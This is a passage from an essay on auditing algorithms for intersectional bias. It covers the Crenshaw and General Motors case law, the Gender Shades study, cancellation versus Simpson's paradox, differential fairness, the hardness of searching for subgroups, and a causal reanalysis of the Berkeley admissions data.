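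The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used the case to introduce intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. Crenshaw argued that the judge had let white women stand for all women and Black men for all Black people, so that the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. The fear of a Pandora's box also looks weaker because a white man who alleges reverse discrimination is combining race and sex too. He usually has white women and Black men among his colleagues, so he would also lose if he had to prove race and sex discrimination separately. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for that reason.

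*Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983) shows how restricting the analysis to a smaller group can make a disparity harder to establish. Moore, a Black woman, alleged that the company discriminated by race and sex in promotions, and her figures showed a significant disparity between men and women. The court would not let her represent all women because she had complained as a Black woman, and it restricted her to statistics about Black women. There were so few of them that they were only two supervisors short of their expected share, and the court would not infer disparate impact from that shortfall. Moore needed figures for a larger group than the General Motors plaintiffs, who had needed separate figures for Black women. An audit should therefore report results for both combined groups, such as Black women, and larger groups, such as all women.

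### Gender Shades

Intersectionality reached computer science largely through *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to *Intersectional Fairness* (2023), the study compared the accuracy of products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ by gender, by skin tone and by both together. All three were more accurate for men than for women and for lighter skin than for darker skin, and they were least accurate for darker-skinned women. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) gives an error rate of about 30% for that group.

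That figure describes products sold in 2018 and may not hold for current ones. But the pattern extends beyond those products. Reviewing the evidence in 2022, Buyl and De Bie wrote that darker-skinned women often face the worst error rates in classification tasks. Yet recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations of attributes, according to Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026).

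People often describe the harm to Black women as more than the sum of its parts, and Crenshaw wrote that the experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Whether this is true of rates depends on whether one adds or multiplies the effects of race and sex. Suppose a program errs on 2% of lighter-skinned men, 6% of lighter-skinned women, 10% of darker-skinned men and 30% of darker-skinned women. Compared with the rate for lighter-skinned men, being a woman adds 4 points and having darker skin adds 8, which predicts 14% for darker-skinned women, less than half the true rate. But being a woman also triples the rate and having darker skin multiplies it by five, which predicts exactly 30%. More photographs would not show which calculation is right, but darker-skinned women have the highest error rate either way.

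Testing sex and skin colour separately would still have revealed disparities here. If the four groups are equal in size, the program errs on 18% of women and 6% of men, and on 20% of darker faces and 4% of lighter ones. These figures understate the highest error rate, but they suggest that it is for darker-skinned women. In other data, the separate tests show no disparity even though the combined groups differ.

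### Cancellation and reversal

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a program that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everybody else. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
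| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but it accepts no Black women and no white men. This is cancellation, in which opposite disparities in smaller groups average out. Kearns and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering, whether or not it is intentional. They found milder versions in real data after applying standard machine-learning methods.

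When the four groups are equal in size, this diagonal pattern is the only way to pass both tests while treating the groups differently. Let a, b, c and d be the rates for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Equal rates by race require a + b = c + d, and equal rates by sex require a + c = b + d. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = c, and then a = d. The gap between a and b can be anything up to 100 percentage points, and neither test shows its size. A table of the four groups reveals the disparity, which would stay hidden even with another million applicants if they were sorted only by race and only by sex.

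*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) illustrates the General Motors case with a table like this one, but the case was not an example of cancellation, because comparing men with women would have shown a large gap. The company conceded that until May 1970 it had kept women off the assembly line, apart from some work such as making seats and upholstery. The judge excused the gap, partly because Missouri law had restricted women's employment.

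Cancellation is easily confused with reversal, the strong form of Simpson's paradox. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of reversal with two genders and two races. The example is about university admissions, with numbers adapted from a well-known comparison of kidney stone treatments.

| Applicants admitted | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
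| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Gender A has a higher admission rate than gender B within each race, by 6 points in one and 4 in the other, but its overall rate is almost 5 points lower. This happens because race 1 has higher admission rates and makes up 77% of gender B's applicants but only 25% of gender A's. If both genders had the racial mix of the whole applicant pool, gender A would lead by 5 points.

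Equalizing the racial mix of male and female applicants would not change the results for the program that accepts only Black men and white women, because the mix is already equal and the program still passes both tests. Cancellation requires gaps in opposite directions and can occur even when composition is equal, whereas reversal requires unequal composition and gaps in the same direction in every stratum.

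The difference matters in practice because men and women are distributed across races in much the same way in most populations. A comparison of the sexes will therefore seldom reverse when an auditor splits it by race, unless something has skewed who applies. Foulds and colleagues suggest that the reversal in their own table came from such a skew, caused by applicants' decisions about whether to apply to the university. Cancellation can happen without such a skew, so it is usually the greater concern for race and sex.

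### From the cells to the larger groups

If every combination of race and sex, or cell, has the same acceptance rate, so does every larger group built from the cells. A larger group's rate is a weighted average of its cells' rates, so if every cell has a rate of 40%, the rate for men, for Black people or for any other union of cells is also 40%, whatever the weights. An auditor who finds the cells equal therefore needs no further checks on race and sex. Equal rates for the sexes and for the races don't guarantee equal rates for the cells, as the program that accepts only Black men and white women shows, so an auditor who has compared only the sexes and the races must still check the cells.

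Real rates are never exactly equal, so Foulds and colleagues proposed a measure, differential fairness, that carries the guarantee over to approximate equality. A process is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of cells s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s) / P(y | t) ≤ e^ε.

ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two cells' acceptance rates or any two cells' rejection rates. If all cells have the same rates, ε is zero.

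In the admissions table, the largest ratio is between rejection rates. The university rejects 31.3% of gender B in race 2 and 6.9% of gender A in race 1, a ratio of 4.53, so ε is 1.511. Comparing only the genders gives an ε of 0.233, and comparing only the races gives 0.867. Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for the cells is always at least as large as ε for any smaller set of the attributes, including a single one. Because a larger group's rate lies within the range of its cells' rates, the ratio between two larger groups can't exceed the largest ratio between cells, even in a reversal.

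A university can pass the 80% test for disparate impact on gender and race separately but fail it when the two are combined. In the table, the lower admission rate is 94% of the higher one when applicants are grouped by gender and 82% when they are grouped by race, so the university passes both times. When they are grouped by both, the lowest rate is 74% of the highest, so the university fails.

In data on real people, an audit by single attributes can greatly understate the disparities between groups. Foulds and colleagues computed ε for a 1994 US census dataset that records whether people have high incomes. It was 0.92 for race, 1.03 for gender and 1.75 for the two together, which correspond to largest ratios of about 2.5, 2.8 and 5.8. Adding nationality raised the ratio to 7.2. ε can never fall when an auditor adds an attribute, but it doesn't have to rise this much.

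A high ε doesn't show that anyone discriminated. Foulds and colleagues argue that equal rates are the ideal because racism, sexism and poverty keep people from reaching their potential, so differences in qualifications are often unjust. Readers who reject this premise will think it unreasonable to expect equal rates from a single employer or lender. For such readers, Foulds and colleagues propose a second measure, the ε of a program minus the ε of the data it learned from. If a lender's past decisions had an ε of 1.0 and its new program has one of 1.2, the program has added 0.2. They call this measure more politically conservative because it doesn't address the unfairness in the original data.

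### Why the guarantee does not extend to departments

Foulds and colleagues also offer a version for cases where the groups differ in a legitimate way, such as the department they apply to. It requires the ratio between groups to stay within e^ε inside each department, so the most unequal department determines ε. They show in Theorem VII.1 that the university as a whole then satisfies the same ε, even if a reversal occurs.

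The theorem is false as printed. Suppose that one department admits 80% of all its applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex, so that ε is zero in both. If 90% of men apply to the lenient department and 90% of women to the strict one, the university admits

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the men, and

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of the women.

The ratio is 2.85, so the overall ε is 1.05, when the theorem promises zero.

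The error lies in one step of the proof in the appendix. The proof writes the ratio of two groups' overall rates as a fraction with a sum over departments c above and below the line:

Σ P(y | s, c) P(c | s) / Σ P(y | t, c) P(c | t).

It then divides every term in the numerator and denominator by P(y | t, c), group t's rate in that department. The denominator now adds up to 1, and the numerator becomes an average of the ratios within departments, none of which exceeds e^ε. But this step is invalid, because every term must be divided by the same number to keep the fraction unchanged, and P(y | t, c) varies by department. In the example, the step divides the lenient department's terms by 0.8 and the strict department's by 0.2, which turns 0.74/0.26 into 1.

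The step would be valid if group t's rate were the same in every department. The theorem would also hold if both groups spread their applications over the departments in the same proportions, because each term in the numerator would then be at most e^ε times the matching term in the denominator. Either assumption rules out a reversal, which is the case the theorem was meant to cover. Without either assumption, the overall ε can exceed the departments' ε by as much as the logarithm of the ratio between group t's highest and lowest departmental rates. In the example, that logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39.

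The theorem about race and sex still holds because its ε covers every pair of cells, including men of one race and women of another. The version for departments does not compare men in the lenient department with women in the strict one, and the difference between those two groups produces the 48-point gap. A university that has checked each department separately therefore has no guarantee about its overall rates.

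### Searching for the worst-treated group

With only race and sex, an auditor can list all the groups and check each one, but the list soon becomes too long to check as attributes are added. A group's description can fix each two-valued attribute at either value or leave it open, so d attributes give 3^d groups, including the group that contains everyone. That is nine groups for two attributes, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for 20.

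Kearns and colleagues therefore treat an audit as a search. The auditor first fixes a class of groups. The class might contain all combinations of attribute values, or all groups that can be defined by assigning points to each attribute and including everyone whose total is above a threshold. The auditor then looks for the group with the highest score, which is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population. The class can't contain every possible set of people, because one such set would be everyone the program rejected.

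This search is as hard as a problem called agnostic learning, the task of finding the rule in a given class that predicts something best, without assuming that any rule in the class predicts it perfectly. To see the connection, suppose a program accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants but only 40 of the 200 in some group. Someone who knew nothing except who belonged to the group could guess that the program had rejected all its members and accepted everyone else. The guess would be right about 160 people in the group and 460 outside it, or 62% of the total, against 50% for a coin toss. In general, if a program accepts half of all applicants, and a group with share α of the population has an acceptance rate β away from one half, the guess is right with probability

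1/2 + 2αβ.

The product αβ is the group's score in the audit. Finding the group with the highest score is therefore the same task as finding the rule that best predicts the program's decisions from protected attributes alone. Kearns and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence and use it to apply known results about the difficulty of learning to auditing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are datasets for which no algorithm can complete the audit in reasonable time as the number of attributes grows, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

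The obstacle is computing time. The amount of data needed to estimate the scores grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, though a small group's own rate remains uncertain. The equivalence also helps, because machine-learning methods that work well in practice can serve as auditors, even without a guarantee of finding the worst group. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search groups defined by points systems over 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. But such methods can miss the worst group, so an audit that uses them and finds no bias doesn't prove there is none.

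Hsu and colleagues showed that auditing remains hard even when the data follow the familiar bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Under a cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can audit all groups defined by points systems, or even reliably tell whether a badly treated group exists. They also found a reasonably fast method for a narrower class of groups, in which the line between members and non-members passes through the centre of the data.

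Newer methods try to find the worst group exactly. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest value, over all groups, of the measure described in the previous section, which is a group's share of the winners minus its share of the losers. In 2025 Němeček and colleagues computed it by mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each attribute value gets a variable that is 1 if the group's description includes it and 0 if not. The software can rule out many groups at once if none of them could have a larger discrepancy than the largest found so far. On census data with up to 14 attributes and more than five billion possible groups, it found the worst group within ten minutes in all but 13 runs. The search left out groups with fewer than ten people.

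In 2026 Němeček and colleagues proved that this measure and the score of Kearns and colleagues always select the same group. If a program accepts a share p of all applicants, then

discrepancy = score / [p × (1 − p)],

and the divisor is the same for every group. In the previous section's example, where half the applicants succeeded, the large group has a score of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and dividing by 0.25 gives its discrepancy of 10 points. The 20 people with no chance at all score only 0.01, so the search of Kearns and colleagues passes over them too.

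The 2026 paper also reran the older search on five sets of Californian census records. When both methods searched groups defined by points systems, the new one consistently found groups with notably more unfairness, though it usually ran out of time before proving that it had found the worst. Someone using the older software could therefore have judged an unfair program to be fair. When the groups were simple combinations of attributes, the new method proved that it had found the worst one, including in a dataset with 56 million combinations.

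These results show that exact audits are feasible for ordinary datasets with a dozen or so attributes. They don't contradict the hardness theorem, which concerns the worst possible data. Hsu and colleagues also object that commercial optimisation software owes some of its speed to shortcuts and rounding that can make it wrongly report that no solution exists. This matters mainly when the software finds no badly treated group, because the auditor then has to trust the result. If it does find one, anyone can check by counting the group's members.

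### Kong's dilemma

Faster searches don't settle which attributes to include. The philosopher Youjin Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticises the usual approach, which counts an algorithm as fair if outcomes are about equally likely in every combination of protected attributes. In a summary for the Blog of the APA, *Unfairness in AI* (2022), Kong describes a dilemma between infinite regress and fairness gerrymandering. Auditors who keep adding attributes will never finish, but if they stop, they leave some group unprotected, which is the problem that checking combinations was meant to solve.

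An audit that combines several attributes can still miss discrimination that depends on another. Suppose a program considers three traits (being Black, being a woman and having a disability), and half of all applicants have each trait, independently of the others. The program accepts everyone who has an odd number of these traits. Each of the four combinations of race and sex then has an acceptance rate of 50%, so an audit of race and sex together finds nothing. Yet the program accepts all non-disabled Black men and rejects all disabled Black men. The same construction works for any number of attributes, so an audit of every combination of four attributes can miss total exclusion that depends on a fifth. But if auditors keep subdividing, they eventually reach groups of one person, each with an acceptance rate of 0% or 100%, and only a program that makes the same decision about everyone would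 pass.

Some computer scientists accept that they must stop dividing people into ever smaller groups at some point, and try to choose that point sensibly. Foulds and colleagues point out that two or three attributes, or roughly four to 32 groups, already give a much better picture than one attribute. Kearns and colleagues would protect every sizeable group in a class fixed beforehand, which covers far more people and at least makes clear who has no protection. *Intersectional Fairness* proposes computing the rates for groups at all levels of detail and examining how they vary, instead of choosing a single level. Researchers would still have to choose the attributes, which determine what the levels are.

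None of these replies helps people in very small groups. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting these groups is an inadequacy of the technical approach, but think it is still worth checking every group that has enough data. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, regard the small size of intersectional groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one, because an auditor has to decide what to conclude about people for whom there is little evidence.

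Kong also objects that focusing too much on ever finer combinations distracts from the social structures that disadvantage women of colour. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, found support for this in a review of 30 papers on AI fairness. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to measurements on subgroups and said little about the social context. But Ovalle and colleagues don't reject such measurements, and they are right not to, because the women at General Motors needed the count of Black women hired each year to show what had happened to them.

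The structural view suggests where to stop adding groups. The dilemma is worst when the groups come from permutation and combination alone, which is what the judge in St. Louis feared. The plant's history was reason enough to test how it treated Black women, without listing every combination of attributes. It had kept women out of most production jobs, and the few it employed in the upholstery department were all white. A history like this is a reason to examine one combination before thousands of others. Other groups may also have suffered, and some people remain unprotected, but an auditor who has a reason for each group can defend stopping there.

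## Choosing what to hold equal between the groups

Two auditors who agree on the groups can still disagree about whether a process is biased. One may compare all women with all men, while the other compares only women and men who are alike in some respect, such as the department they applied to. In the best-known example, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, comparing all applicants showed a large disadvantage for women, while comparing applicants to the same department showed a small advantage.

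### The Berkeley admissions

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's graduate departments, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In their 1975 paper *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell tried to find out who was responsible for the gap. All three worked at Berkeley, and Hammel was an associate dean of the division that handled the applications.

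"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" begins with the simplest test. Berkeley admitted 41% of all applicants, so about 1,771 women would have got in if sex made no difference. Only 1,494 did, a shortfall of 277 that is far too large to put down to chance. The test assumes that men and women who apply in the same field are equally qualified. It also assumes that the proportion of women among a field's applicants is unrelated to how hard the field is to enter, or to anything else that affects admission.

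Professors in each department made most of the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the shortfall of women. They excluded 16 of the 101 departments, which had no female applicants or had rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. These figures did not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

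The second assumption was false. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and they tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This pattern can produce an overall gap even if every department treats men and women alike, as in the example of the lenient and strict departments.

To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by the department's overall admission rate, then added up the results:

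expected women = Σ (women applying to d) × (admission rate of d), summing over the departments d.

The expected number of women admitted, summed over all 101 departments, is about 1,434, which is 60 fewer than the number who got in. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Women's choice of departments lowered the expected number from 1,771 to 1,434, a drop of 337. The departments' decisions offset 60 of that, which leaves the original shortfall of 277.

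In the four previous years, the same method gave surpluses of 24, 25 and 7 women and a shortfall of 4, none of them statistically significant. Bickel and colleagues warn that a total near zero could result from surpluses in some departments cancelling shortfalls in others, so they combined each department's figures over the five years. Two departments had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and two significantly fewer men. At one of the first two, a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men, had probably lowered the share of women for a time. Most of the departments that favoured women seemed to be trying to correct long-standing shortages of women.

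Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees were fair on the whole and that the disparity arose earlier, because women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards certain fields. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and schools and colleges had prepared fewer women for it. The fields women entered instead were more crowded and less well funded. Fewer of their students finished, and those who did often had worse job prospects. The paper states that fair admissions don't rule out bias elsewhere in education.

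### One table, two causal stories

Bickel and colleagues divided the applicants by department because departments made the decisions. They could not have learned from the admission figures alone that this was the right division, because a confounder and a mediator can produce the same numbers.

The lender with two branches, where 90% of group A applied at branch 1 and 90% of group B at branch 2, shows why. Suppose the groups are the members of two churches. If people are born into a church, and each church encourages its members to use the branch where it keeps its own money, the branch is a mediator. If people instead join whichever church is popular in their town, and each town has one branch, the branch stands for the town. The town is a confounder because it affects both which church people join and whether they get a loan.

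Both versions can produce exactly the same table, because the probability of any combination of church, branch and loan is the same product in either order:

P(church) × P(branch | church) × P(loan | church, branch) = P(branch) × P(church | branch) × P(loan | church, branch).

The left side follows the order of events in the first version, and the right side follows the order in the second. Both versions would fit a million more loan records equally well, but they imply opposite effects of belonging to church B. In the first, being born into B instead of A lowers a person's chance of a loan from 74% to 36%. In the second, joining B instead of A raises it by ten percentage points, because the person still lives in the same town and uses the same branch.

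An analyst who knows the causes can decide what to hold equal by using the back-door rule, which Pearl (2013) explains in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and traces every route between the group and the outcome. Routes that follow the arrows from the group to the outcome carry the group's effect. Routes that begin with an arrow pointing into the group carry a spurious association, because something else is influencing who belongs to the group. The analyst must block all the spurious routes by holding suitable circumstances equal, and must not hold equal anything that the group itself affects. If the circumstances Z meet both conditions, then

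P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z), summing over the values z.

Here do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, as in a randomised experiment, instead of observing it. Both groups get the same weights P(z), so this is the reweighting that put group B ahead by 60% to 50% in the lender example. The calculation gives the effect of church membership in the version where the town comes first. In the version where people are born into a church, the rule forbids holding the branch equal, and the effect is the difference between the overall rates, 74% and 36%.

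Holding more things equal can create an association that wasn't there before. This happens when the thing held equal is a common effect of two causes. Pearl's example is a pair of coins tossed independently. Once someone reports that at least one landed tails, a head on the first coin means a tail on the second. Similarly, suppose a firm hires anyone with either a degree or a relative on the board. An audit of only the people hired would find that everyone without a degree has a relative on the board, even if the two are unrelated among applicants. Pearl also shows that it can be a mistake to hold equal something that happened before people entered the groups being compared, so timing alone isn't enough to decide what to hold equal.

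At Berkeley, sex influenced which department people applied to, so the back-door rule forbids holding department equal. Little or nothing influences both a person's sex and a committee's decision, so there is no spurious route to block, at least if one takes the pool of applicants as given. The undivided rates therefore measure the total effect of sex on admission, which was to lower a woman's chance by about ten percentage points. (Whether it makes sense to speak of varying someone's sex or race alone is a separate dispute.)

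### The direct effect of sex

A committee accused of discrimination will reply that it had no part in women's choice of department. To test this defence, one needs the effect of sex that does not pass through that choice, called the natural direct effect. For Berkeley, it is the result of an imaginary experiment, proposed by Pearl, in which every woman applies to the same department as before but writes "male" on the form. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, explain that the change in the women's admission rate would be

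Σ [P(admitted | man, d) − P(admitted | woman, d)] × P(d | woman),

provided that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of department and admission. The bracket is the gap within each department, and the weight is the share of women who applied there.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments, which received 2,691 applications from men and 1,835 from women, over a third of the total.

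| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| B | 63% | 68% | 21% | 1% |
| C | 37% | 34% | 12% | 32% |
| D | 33% | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| E | 28% | 24% | 7% | 21% |
| F | 6% | 7% | 14% | 19% |

The six Berkeley departments show how much the answer depends on the weight given to each department. Berkeley is the standard example of a reversal, but it isn't one in the strict sense, because men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E.

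| Mix of departments | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sex's own | 44.5% | 30.3% | −14 points |
| Women's, for both sexes | 30.3% | 30.3% | 0 points |
| All applicants', for both sexes | 38.8% | 42.9% | 4 points |
| Men's, for both sexes | 44.5% | 51.5% | 7 points |

The second row gives the natural direct effect for women, whose overall admission rate would have been the same if they had written "male" on the form. The third row uses the weights of the back-door formula and is the comparison that the University of Pennsylvania recommends to students. The last row covers the opposite experiment, in which the men write "female" and their admission rate rises by seven percentage points.

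The last three rows all hold department equal, but they differ because of department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's. Department A received 6% of the women's applications, 21% of all applications and 31% of the men's. Without it, the rates in the third row would both be about 33%. If female applicants complain about how the committees treated them, the women's mix is the right one to use, because it weights each department by how many women applied to it.

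The natural direct effect can be zero even when individual departments treat women and men differently because, as Bhadane and colleagues point out, biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum. Some of that happened here. Women got about 34 fewer places in departments C and E than they would have at the men's rates, and about 34 more in the other four. The gaps in C and E are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in A is not.

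### Whose decision is in question

The usual advice is not to hold a mediator equal, but Bickel and colleagues held one equal, and most later writers agree with them. The reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that questions about discrimination often concern one route from group to outcome, not the total effect. In its example, a Black job candidate lacks qualifications because of earlier discrimination. Her race has affected her chance of getting the job, but an employer who would have rejected a white candidate with the same qualifications has not discriminated against her.

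The same reasoning applies to the admissions committees. The English professors could choose only among the people who applied to English, so it is fair to judge them by how they treated those people. This test is less clearly fair if a department's own conduct affects who applies. If engineering had been known for treating women badly, only a few very determined women might have applied, and equal admission rates would not have shown that women had an equal chance of studying there.

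A comparison of women's and men's chances of getting a graduate degree should not hold department equal, because being steered towards crowded fields is one way women could lose out. The comparison should therefore include the 337 places. The choice is less clear when judging the university as a whole, because it is responsible for only some of the causes. It doesn't decide what girls learn at school, but if it chooses to fund engineering more generously than English, it is partly responsible for English having so few places.

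The hardest cases involve a factor that the decision-maker has itself assessed. For example, a university might rate each applicant's character before deciding whom to admit. It rates 60 of 100 applicants from group A highly and 40 of 100 from group B, then admits half of those with high ratings and a tenth of the others, whatever their group. The admission rates are 34% for A and 26% for B, but there is no gap among applicants with the same rating. If the ratings are accurate, the lack of a gap is a defence against a claim of bias. But if the raters were prejudiced, holding the rating equal hides the discrimination, because the prejudice affected admissions only through the rating. No number of admission records can show which is true, but it would help to have new raters judge the same files with names and photographs removed.

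Leaving some applicants out of the comparison is another way of holding something equal. Suppose a university admits 90% of recruited athletes and 10% of everyone else, and that athletes make up 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A but 20 of 1,000 in group B. With everyone included, it admits 18% of A and about 12% of B. Without the athletes, it admits 10% of each. The comparison without athletes is right for judging how admissions officers read ordinary applications, but wrong for judging the university, because the university chose which sports to recruit for.

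When a selection process has several stages, the groups can be compared at each stage or only on the final result. Suppose an employer gives applicants a written test and interviews those who pass. In group A, 80% pass the test and 25% of those who pass are hired. In group B, 50% pass and 40% of those who pass are hired. The employer therefore hires 20% of each group, which will satisfy someone who wants the groups equally represented in the workforce. But a member of group B who could have done the job and failed an irrelevant test gains nothing from the higher hiring rate among members of B who passed. The test pass rates are the relevant figures for her complaint.

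The interview figures are also hard to interpret, because they include only people who passed the test. If the test was unfairly hard for group B, the members of B who passed may be better candidates than the members of A who passed, and their higher success rate in interviews may reflect merit rather than generous interviewers.

### An unrecorded cause of both department and admission

Bhadane and colleagues recount a similar objection to the Berkeley analysis by the statistician William Kruskal. He pointed out that comparing women and men within departments can mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both which department people choose and whether they get in. His example was an applicant's home state. Technical skill could be another such factor.

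Differences in preparation could hide discrimination. Suppose 100 men apply to physics, half of them well prepared and half poorly prepared. Only well-prepared women dare to apply, and there are 50 of them. The committee admits 80% of the well-prepared men, 40% of the poorly prepared men and 60% of the women. It therefore admits 60% of each sex, even though its admission rate for women is 20 percentage points lower than for men with the same preparation. Sex and preparation may be unrelated among students in general, but both affect who applies to physics, so looking only at applicants creates an association between them, as the report about the coins did.

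Bickel and colleagues had ruled out this possibility by assuming that men and women in the same field were equally qualified. They noted that researchers could in theory check this assumption with test scores and undergraduate grades, but they thought the practical difficulties would be enormous.

Bhadane and colleagues asked what remains of the conclusion without that assumption. They allowed any unrecorded cause of department choice and admission, and looked for evidence that sex also had a direct effect. If it had none, then for every department d

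max P(d, admitted | sex) + max P(d, rejected | sex) ≤ 1,

where each maximum is the larger of the figures for men and women. P(d, admitted | sex) is the share of all applicants of that sex who applied to d and got in. If the sum exceeded 1 for any department, a process with no direct effect of sex could not have produced the data, given their other assumptions. In the six largest departments the condition held with near certainty, and they concluded that the available data leave the question of fairness "undecidable".

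That verdict is correct, but the test could not have detected even total exclusion of women, because applicants were spread over too many departments. The largest sum for any of the six departments is 0.32, in department C. If every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female ones, the largest sum would still have been only 0.44. The test is this weak because Bhadane and colleagues place no limit on the unrecorded cause. It could lead men to apply only to departments that would admit them anyway, and women only to departments that would reject them anyway. Few people would believe this of a real university. The direct effect cannot be identified from a table of sex, department and admission, but information about applicants' preparation could narrow the possibilities a good deal.

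### Reversals without a common cause

Pearl argues that Simpson's paradox is "resolved" because causal diagrams show when a reversal can occur and which table to use. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding*, agree that this account covers many important cases but describe others where a causal question arises and confounding does not explain the paradox.

Chance can produce such cases. In one example, selfish animals have more offspring than altruistic ones in both of two groups, by an average of 4 to 3 in the first and 2 to 1 in the second. Overall, altruists have more, by 2.6 to 2.4, because 80% of the first group are altruists and 80% of the second are selfish. This uneven distribution may be an accident, for example if the groups descend from a few founders who happened to differ. A firm with two small offices could show the same pattern if most of its women happened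 to work at the office with fewer promotions. More data help, since large chance imbalances are very rare in large samples.

More data don't help when the variable is a sum of parts with different effects. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In invented figures from Dong and colleagues, half the patients develop the disease whether their total cholesterol is low or high. But when the patients are divided by HDL, those with high total cholesterol develop it more often, both where HDL is low (62% against 57%) and where it is high (44% against 40%). Among people with similar HDL, a higher total mostly means more LDL. HDL is part of total cholesterol rather than a cause of it, so it is not a confounder here. An auditor who holds "total debt" equal between two groups of borrowers may have the same difficulty, since a mortgage and an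 unpaid credit card can indicate very different risks.

The disagreement is partly about words. Dong and colleagues follow Pearl in using "confounding" broadly, to include failing to hold a mediator equal when estimating the direct effect. Under the narrower definition, where a confounder must be a common cause, the Berkeley figures show the paradox without confounding. Under either definition, an auditor who has accounted for every common cause may still make a misleading comparison.

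### Records that fit two verdicts

Auditors of algorithms often have even less information than the Berkeley table provides. Many see only each person's group, the algorithm's prediction and what happened later. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a test of fairness "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of these three things. The tests in the COMPAS dispute are oblivious, and so is the one that Hardt and colleagues propose, equalized odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same in each group. They prove that situations can have the same joint distribution even when their causes differ and people might judge them differently, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

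Two imaginary lenders each lend to 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and charge less interest to borrowers with a good score. Their records are identical.

| | Good score | Of these, repaid | Poor score | Of these, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 72 | 20 | 6 |
| Group B | 40 | 36 | 60 | 18 |

The first lender gives good scores to people with steady jobs. Regardless of group or interest rate, 90% of borrowers with steady jobs repay, compared with 30% of the rest. The second lender ignores jobs and assigns scores by lottery, giving members of A an 80% chance of a good score and members of B a 40% chance. It charges people with poor scores so much interest that only 30% of them can repay, while 90% of those with good scores do. The first lender has found a real difference in risk, though the difference may have unjust causes. The second discriminates openly, and its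 high interest rates cause the defaults that seem to justify its scores.

Every oblivious test gives both lenders the same result. Their scores are calibrated within groups, since 90% of people with good scores and 30% of people with poor scores repay in both A and B. Both lenders also fail equalized odds, because 92% of the people in A who repaid had good scores, compared with 67% in B. An auditor can't tell from these records which lender they are dealing with. A column for employment or an experiment that assigned interest rates at random would distinguish the two.

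Hardt and colleagues defend oblivious tests on practical grounds. The formula behind a score and the data used to build it are often secret, and going further requires subjective judgements or causal assumptions about particular features, which they want to avoid. This is a good reason to use such tests for a first check, but a verdict still requires those assumptions, as the second lender's case shows.

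### Comparing how well a model performs

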